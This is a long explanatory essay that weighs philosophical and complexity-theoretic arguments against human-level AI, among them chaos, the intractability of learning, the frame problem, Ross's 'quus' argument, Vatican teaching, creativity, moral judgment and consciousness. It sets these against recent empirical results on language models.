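The weather is a familiar example. If an error of one millimetre doubles every day, it exceeds 1,000 kilometres after 30 days.

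Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict such systems in detail far ahead. But their fourth premise must hold for all future mathematics, and Rapaport objects that they support it only with the failures of present methods. There is a proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, and that proof covers even methods nobody has thought of yet. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility but do not prove it. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever exist, but both could have been wrong.

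The accuracy a model needs also depends on its purpose. No general formula gives the exact motion of even three bodies under gravity, yet NASA's DART probe hit a small asteroid in 2022. Simon cites this mission as a reason to think people can often find an adequate approximation if they try hard enough.

Landgrebe and Smith considered language a clear case of a system too complex to model. In the first edition of their book, they said nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. LLMs now respond appropriately in most conversations, so a model of a complex system can be very useful without being complete.

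### Modelling a brain and matching what it does

The argument's second premise equates building an equal of the brain with modelling the brain. Rapaport distinguishes simulation, producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulation, going through the same steps. A calculator gives the right answer to 47 × 36 without imitating how a child carries digits. People also made tide tables long before they knew what caused the tides. Researchers quoted by Radboud University use the tide example to warn that AI models do not explain the behaviour they predict. The warning is fair, but the example also shows that a good prediction does not require an explanation.

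A human-level machine only has to match what people can do, so it may not need a model of the brain. Even an engineer who wanted to copy how brains work would not have to predict what any particular brain will do. Simon compares this to modelling hurricanes. A forecaster cannot say to the minute when a certain hurricane will reach land, but can build a model that produces typical hurricanes. A human-level machine need not predict what a certain person will say next Tuesday, since other people cannot do that either. Chaos is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to upload their mind to a computer, because the copy might soon behave differently from the original.

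Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an intelligent machine would have to cope with complex systems around it, such as markets and the weather. But people cope with these without predicting them accurately, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. Landgrebe and Smith similarly want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not that reliable either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total.

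Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that only something as complex as a brain can be intelligent. Simon sees no clear reason why a digital system could not be complex in the required sense. In the Game of Life, a program in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by simple rules, patterns move, collide and change one another. A neural network's weights change throughout training, and small differences can change the result. These examples are debatable, because this kind of complexity requires several physical forces, and a program has those only if simulated forces count. But Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that intelligence needs real forces.

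### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human cognition is a computation that some program could in theory reproduce. But it claims to prove that machine learning cannot find such a program in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

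Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

where:

- Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a randomly drawn situation.
- |B| is the number of possible behaviours, and |B_s| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*.
- n is the length of the situation's description in bits.
- ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

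Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and, in any given situation, a person might show either of two. A program that chose at random would seem human 25% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program has to seem human only 25.01% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to say which. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. One example,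 from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring territories match.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the whole process several times, and keep the best program.
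4. If this program does clearly better than guessing, a short program that works must exist. If it does not, there is almost certainly no such program.
5. The method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and that scaling up to real-world complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. It argues that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human. It also argues that learning one ability at a time would not help, because a quick way to learn and combine all the abilities would be a quick way to solve the whole problem.

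### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof has a gap at step 2. That step requires a method that can learn from any examples a computer could efficiently generate. To build human-like AI, engineers need only a method that can learn from examples of human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already believed, but it does not show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

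The proof does not distinguish human behaviour from easier tasks. If it worked for human behaviour, it would also work for labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify accurately more than a decade ago. Guerzhoy adds an even simpler case, telling bright pictures from dark ones.

Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij stresses that the examples cannot be completely arbitrary, since a computer has to be able to generate them efficiently. But this condition excludes very little, because it allows labels that come from a cryptographic function designed to look random, and people do not generally behave like that. Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale. To prove this, they would need a fact about human behaviour that makes it hard to learn.

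One such fact might be that people can follow almost any procedure, including encrypting a message with a secret key. Without the key, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the result, so this would not put machines below the human level.

The assumption that human cognition is a computation also creates a problem for van Rooij and colleagues. If it is true, a child's brain is a learning method that acquires human behaviour from limited experience. The child succeeds because evolution supplied a suitable inductive bias. Engineers may never find one as good, but the theorem does not show that they can't.

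In Hirahara's hard cases, a standard method quickly finds a rule that fits the examples, and the hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do as well. An engineer who only wanted correct answers could keep the longer rule. Other cases are hard even without such a tight limit on length, if certain assumptions from cryptography are true, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them.

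Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Pretraining is a version of the same task, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. Suppose a writer might plausibly choose any of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A random choice would be plausible 0.1% of the time, while a current LLM's choice is plausible almost every time. The theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so its defenders can predict that models will fail in longer and stranger ones, but they have not proved this and it needs to be tested.

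Even a sound proof would limit how human-like a machine could be, not how capable it could be. A chess program that beats every person could still fail AI-by-Learning, because it often chooses moves that no person would.

### What "intractable" means after October 2026

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem assumes that no polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that most experts believe such assumptions but nobody has proved them.

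The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". According to the hypothesis, the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it by finding a faster method, and both companies released versions of their proofs in Lean. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method also counts the solutions, which is generally harder than finding out whether there are any. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker time limit, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

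The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the AI-by-Learning theorem, because Hirahara proved NP-hardness without using the hypothesis. The new method for 3-SAT does not run in polynomial time, so it does not settle whether P = NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out.

However, the refutation weakens the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". A problem is intractable if the time it needs grows faster than every polynomial, and this can happen much more slowly than exponential growth. The middle column below is a hypothetical example:

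| n | n³ (polynomial) | 2^√n (neither) | 2^n (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 400 | 64,000,000 | 1,048,576 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |

A method that takes 2^√n steps does not count as tractable, yet at n = 100 it would be about a thousand times faster than one that takes n³. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a common reason to expect that running times for hard problems would grow more like the last column. AI-by-Learning might still take exponential time, but its NP-hardness alone does not show this.

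The refutation does not make human-level AI easier to build. According to Tamindir, Anthropic's paper says that the result implies nothing about solving such formulas in practice. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he expects almost no one to see immediate consequences.

These results all concern the worst case, and people often solve particular examples of problems that are hard in general. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, though the mathematical question is still open.

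Guerzhoy also points out that evolution is a physical process that produced human intelligence. If no physical process could do this in a feasible amount of time, evolution must have been exponentially lucky. The observation selection effect allows for such luck, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it occurred.

### Knowing what matters

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty for programs that reason by logic. If a robot paints a wall, its program has to infer that the wall has changed colour and that the table hasn't moved. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, it might need almost 100,000 separate statements about what each action leaves unchanged. Logicians later found ways to state once that everything stays the same unless an action changes it.

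Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of knowing what is relevant. Suppose Maya is making pasta with pesto when a friend texts, "Running late, bringing Tom." Maya remembers that Tom once became ill after eating a cake with nuts. She checks the jar of pesto, finds that it contains cashews, and makes tomato sauce in a clean pan instead. The message did not mention food, and she never considered the colour of Tom's coat or the price of the pasta.

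A program that examined everything it knew before acting would take far too long. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and any of them might matter. The rule "check whether guests have allergies" would help with a guest who has an allergy, but it wouldn't stop the program from serving a wine sauce to a guest who has stopped drinking. The program could use another rule to choose between rules, but it would also have to know when that rule applied.

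Hubert Dreyfus concluded that no list of rules could replace a person's sense of what matters, which he thought depended on having a human body and human needs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the frame problem might be too hard for the usual kind of computation. Guerzhoy notes that the general problem is intractable, but that Fodor did not claim people always solve it exactly. People sometimes make mistakes such as forgetting a guest's allergy, and a machine that made them no more often would still be human-level.

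LLMs do not work through a list of facts or written rules about relevance. When a model processes a token, its attention mechanism gives each token in the text so far a score and turns the scores into weights:

weight = e^score ÷ (the sum of e^score over all the tokens)

If three words have scores of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the first has the most influence on the next step of the calculation. A model runs many such mechanisms at once, and training sets the numbers that produce the scores. Learning these numbers avoids Dreyfus's objection to hand-written rules, but it does not guarantee that the model will give the most weight to what matters.

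In "Naturalizing Relevance Realization" (2024), Johannes Jaeger and colleagues make a stronger claim, which applies to learned programs too. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A program can solve only a well-defined problem.
2. The world does not present well-defined problems, so an agent first has to pick out what matters.
3. Living things can do this because they have to keep themselves alive, and some things therefore matter to them.
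4. No formal procedure can fully capture how they do it.

Therefore, cognition is not computation.

The first premise is true of an LLM only in a narrow sense. The LLM performs a well-defined calculation at each step, but by repeating that calculation it can respond to a vague request such as "help me with dinner". Brain cells likewise follow definite physical laws, and people can deal with vague problems. The fourth premise depends on the word "fully", because a procedure that captured most of what people do could be enough for human-level ability.

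The success of software agents counts against the claim that machines cannot pick out what matters. An agent told only that an app has become slow has to decide which of thousands of files to read and what to measure. In METR's longer tasks, a model has to keep making such choices. Agents are still bad at deciding which problems are worth solving. For example, the new AI tests they designed were useless. Jaeger and colleagues would expect this weakness, but it could also result from a lack of suitable training.

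They could reply that people had already decided what was relevant when they wrote the training text and chose the tasks. Jaeger has called AI "algorithmic mimicry" in the title of another paper. But people also learn much of what is relevant from parents, teachers and colleagues. If every success by a machine counts as mimicry, no behaviour could refute the claim, so it sets no limit on what machines can do.

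To be testable, the claim that only living things can pick out what matters would have to predict a failure by machines. Researchers could give AI agents and newly hired people the same unfamiliar office job and hide one unusual fact among thousands of ordinary records, such as a note that two customers with the same name are different people. Nobody would mention the note, and each trial would use a different kind of fact. If the claim is right, the agents should miss such facts far more often than the new employees, and further training should not close the gap.

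## Claims that only humans can understand, create and judge morally

Someone who accepts that an AI system can prove theorems may still deny that it understands them. They may mean that the system will fail at something people can do, such as using a theorem in an unfamiliar setting. Or they may be making a claim about what understanding consists of or feels like, so that a system could give every right answer and still not understand. Test results can refute the first claim, but they can refute the second only if its defenders say how a lack of understanding would change the system's answers. The same distinction applies to claims about creating things and making moral judgments.

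Salvaggio says that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law, which is not the same as knowing it. How much this difference matters depends on the task. It hardly matters for computer code, but a lonely person may want someone who cares, and a machine that only behaves as if it cared would not provide that.

### The whole person

The Catholic Church's claim is mainly about what intelligence is. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note from two Vatican departments, describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, body and soul, which includes loving, choosing and seeking the truth about God as well as reasoning. It says that "intelligence" in AI means only that a system produces suitable responses, however it produces them, and concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

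The Church accepts that AI often matches or surpasses people's speed and skill, for example in producing text and images. If AI produced a new proof or scored higher on a test, that would therefore not count against the Church's position.

No experiment could test the claim that God gives souls to people but not to machines. Turing did not accept this claim, but he answered it in theological terms. He thought that saying God could not give a soul to a machine limited God's power. He compared people who build thinking machines to parents, who also only provide a home for souls that God creates.

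However, some of the Vatican's statements are about ability, and evidence could count against them. The two departments say that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and that no device working only with data can measure up to what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. They also give the example of a friend who knows the right thing to say. Researchers could ask seriously ill people to compare advice from a model with advice from people who have had the same illness, without telling them which is which. If the patients consistently found the model's advice wiser, it would be hard to argue that learning from data must produce worse advice. The Church could still correctly say that the model had never been ill, but that would not be a claim about its ability.

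The departments also worry that defining intelligence by tasks will lead people to value one another for the work they can do. They insist that an unconscious person has the same dignity as anyone else. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a letter on AI signed that May, is also about safeguarding the human person. Equal dignity is a good reason not to base human worth on ability, but it would be just as good a reason if machines could do everything that people can.

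### Adding and quadding

The American philosopher James Ross argued, without relying on revelation, that thinking cannot be wholly physical. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, puts the argument like this:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.

Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes arithmetic and logic. It is determinate if there is a fact about exactly which operation the thinker is carrying out. To show why a physical process is never determinate in this sense, Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, borrowed an example that the philosopher Saul Kripke had published in 1982. Kripke invented an operation called "quus":

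x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose a calculator has never received a number as large as 57, and all its answers so far fit both "plus" and "quus". Given 68 and 57, it should answer 125 if it is adding and 5 if it is "quadding". Testing it with larger numbers does not show which function it is computing, because someone can always define a version of quus with a higher limit. Ross describes one that differs from addition only after 10⁴⁰ years.

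Examining the circuits may not settle the matter either. If the calculator shows 5, it could be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine. *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) argues that the difference depends on what the designer intended, which is not a physical property of the machine. Ross concludes that machines only simulate adding, much as puppets simulate walking.

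Ross argues that a critic cannot consistently claim that people, too, only simulate adding, because the critic needs a definite idea of adding to deny that people do it. If people never reasoned in a definite logical form, the critic's own argument would not be valid.

Philosophers have objected mainly to the second premise. Peter Dillard, who had already criticised Ross in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), compared addition to mitosis, the process in which a cell copies its chromosomes and divides. He imagined "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for a huge number of divisions and then produces different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, but nobody concludes that mitosis isn't real or isn't physical. Feser replies that the comparison fails because mitosis, unlike a thought, has no meaning. That difference is real, but Ross still needs a reason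 why meaning in particular cannot be physical. Rival descriptions are not enough to show this, since mitosis has them too.

Another reply is that a calculator adds because of what it would do if someone entered other numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* sets out two difficulties with this. The first is that some numbers are too long for any person or machine to process. The second is that someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If what she means depends only on what she would answer, then 28 is correct for the operation she means, and she has made no mistake. Simon Blackburn answered the first difficulty by comparing it to ordinary physical tendencies, such as a glass being fragile because of how it would respond to endlessly many possible blows, though it will receive only a few. The second difficulty is harder to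 answer.

Kripke's puzzle is also a problem for Ross's own view, because Kripke applied it to minds. No image or feeling in a person's mind settles whether she means plus or quus. Feser answers that a concept is not an image, since people understand the difference between a shape with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002 but cannot picture it. This shows that understanding is more than having mental pictures, but it does not explain how an immaterial thought comes to mean plus. If Feser can say that such a thought simply has a definite meaning, a materialist can say the same about a brain state, and Ross's argument gives no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

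Even if the argument is sound, it puts no limit on what a machine can do. A machine that simulates addition can give the same answers as one that really adds for far longer than any practical use would require. Ross himself allows that machines may get the right results more reliably than people.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) defends the view that LLMs already have general intelligence. Feser (2026) argues against this view in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, using an analogy with stage magic. However good their tricks look, Penn and Teller are not doing real magic, because they use sleight of hand. Feser says that programs likewise only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. But everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, while people disagree about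 whether processing symbols by their form can amount to thinking. Nerve cells also respond to the physical properties of signals. Feser can accept this because he thinks the intellect is immaterial, but then the analogy depends on Ross's argument.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) turned Kripke's puzzle into a test of ability. They gave ten language models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers but 39% with 35-digit numbers. Of its 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps.

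A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the rule it was given, since it may have used a different method. But the models tested were small or older, and the researchers did not test people, who also make mistakes when adding 35-digit numbers by hand. Better training could remove such failures, but that could not refute Ross, who would say that even a machine with a perfect score was only simulating.

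### Originality

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people underestimated this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also asked how anyone could be sure their own original work had not grown from what their teachers taught them. Surprise alone is a low standard, since dice can surprise people too. But Lovelace's remark no longer describes computers accurately. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, so nobody could have told GPT-5.6 Sol which steps to take.

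A better standard comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who defined a creative idea in *The Creative Mind* (1990) as one that is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. Boden also distinguished three ways of being creative:

- **Combining familiar ideas**, as when a poet compares a marriage to a lighthouse.
- **Exploring an existing style or set of rules**, as when a jazz musician improvises a solo.
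- **Transforming the rules**, as when Arnold Schoenberg gave up the idea that a piece of music needs a home key.

Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem was new in history and valuable to mathematicians. It was probably exploration, since Claude worked within accepted mathematics. Cases in which AI has transformed the rules of a field, as Schoenberg did, are harder to find, but hardly any people do this either.

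Literary writing is a different kind of test because no proof checker can verify that a paragraph is good. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had AI models and writers with graduate training imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives odds ratios for the expert readers, where 1 means no preference and a number above 1 means they preferred the AI.

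| AI system | Closeness to the author's style | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Models with instructions and examples | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT after extra training on the author's books | 8.16 | 1.87 |

The experts strongly preferred the human passages until ChatGPT received extra training on the author's complete works, after which they preferred the AI passages. The original failure was therefore not a permanent limit on what a machine without human experience can write. But the task was to imitate an existing style in a passage far shorter than a novel, so the result does not show that a model could develop a style worth imitating.

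It is also easier to have an idea that sounds new than one that works. In an earlier experiment, reviewers judged research ideas from an AI system to be more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas of both kinds, each spending more than 100 hours. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, which removed the AI's earlier advantage. The system is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons that judge ideas before anyone has tried them.

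None of these comparisons answers the objection that a machine has nothing to express. A poem about grief may move a reader partly because someone was grieving. If the reader learns that no one was, the poem may lose some of its value, as a soldier's diary would if it turned out to be forged. This objection is about the poem's origin, so it gives no reason to expect that readers who don't know the origin will find a machine's poem worse.

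### Moral judgment

Giving good moral advice is different from being morally responsible, since a person can advise well without being responsible for what happens next, and can be responsible for a decision that was badly wrong. Most of the evidence on AI concerns the quality of its advice.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. This refutes the claim that a machine cannot produce moral advice that people respect. The ratings don't establish whether the advice was right, because the participants may have been responding to a polite and balanced tone.

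Researchers can test whether moral advice is consistent without agreeing on the right answers. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) and found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", which is useless to someone who has to do one or the other. People did not show this tendency. The models also had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the biases probably come from how developers train models and not from a limit on machines.

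The Vatican holds that only humans are truly moral agents, because only they decide freely, have a conscience and accept the consequences. It therefore wants people to bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI.

This mattered in a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. When the airline refused to pay, it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate him. If the tribunal had accepted it, Moffatt would have had a claim only against a chatbot, which had no money or anything else to lose.

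The law holds companies answerable even though they have no conscience, and legislators could in theory do the same for AI systems that held money or insurance. This would not make the systems guilty in the Vatican's sense. A model's advice is not worse merely because nobody can blame the model. Doctors rely on medical textbooks, which cannot be guilty of anything. Young children can recognise that a punishment is unfair long before anyone holds them fully responsible for their actions, so the ability to make moral judgements does not depend on full responsibility.

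The Vatican says that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy, because emotions involve the body and a person's whole way of relating to the world. A model may still recognise that someone is frightened and respond helpfully. Whether it can feel anything in return depends on whether it is conscious.

### Consciousness

Searle, who devised the Chinese room, also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

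Some simulations, however, produce the real thing. A program that simulates a person playing chess makes real chess moves, which can beat a real opponent. Rain has to be made of water, but a chess move can be made by moving a piece of wood or changing what is on a screen. Searle's example therefore illustrates his view well, but it is not an argument for it unless he can show that understanding or consciousness is more like rain than like chess. Ross denies that even a simulation of adding is real adding, whereas functionalists think that pain, like a chess move, does not require a particular material.

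In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. If so, a computer simulation of a brain might not be conscious, just as a simulation of rain makes nothing wet. An engineer can copy a program from one computer to another without changing it, but nobody can separate what a brain does from what it is made of so neatly, because the activity of nerve cells changes their structure and chemistry. Seth also thinks that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things like heart rate and temperature. In his view, emotions and moods are how this control feels from the inside. Artificial systems with simulated needs, like the ones Kadambi and colleagues propose, would not have living cells that must keep rebuilding themselves.

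Seth presents this view as plausible, not proven. Everything that people agree is conscious is alive, but this has the same weakness as the observation that every agreed example of intelligence has a body. Chalmers argues against the view by imagining surgeons who replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person would still behave normally and say that coffee smelled wonderful. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish without the person being able to notice or mention it, which Chalmers finds very implausible. Seth doubts that such chips are possible, because a nerve cell's signals depend on its metabolism and the other processes that keep it alive. The thought experiment therefore shows only what would follow if such chips existed.

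Seth separates intelligence, which is about doing things, from consciousness, which is about having experiences. An animal that could never learn chess can still be in pain, and he sees no good reason to expect that a machine will start to feel once it becomes clever enough. It could outperform people at every intellectual task and feel nothing. People tend to assume otherwise because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans.

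Feser also separates feeling from intellect, but he sees intellect, rather than feeling, as the hard part to build. Following Aristotle, he regards pain and sensation as bodily processes that people share with other animals, while he considers the ability to form concepts and reason with them immaterial. On his view, a dog is conscious but has no intellect, and a computer has neither.

Brain damage provides some evidence about whether people need consciousness to act intelligently. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man, known as TN, whose strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He said he could see nothing, but he walked down a corridor full of boxes and chairs without hitting any of them. His brain could use visual information he was not aware of. But people with this condition, called blindsight, seldom use such information unless someone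 asks them to try. Perhaps conscious experience helps people use what they know in new ways, or perhaps the damage that removes the experience also cuts off other parts of the brain.

Some researchers think consciousness and intelligence are hard to separate. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. This sharing also helps solve unfamiliar problems. If the theory is right, engineers who built this sharing into a machine to make it more intelligent might also make it conscious.

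Penrose goes further, holding that genuine intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. He therefore expected a machine without awareness to fail at some things people can do, including advanced mathematics. But Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, so anyone who still agrees with Penrose must either accept that Claude has some awareness or stop citing research mathematics as work that requires it.
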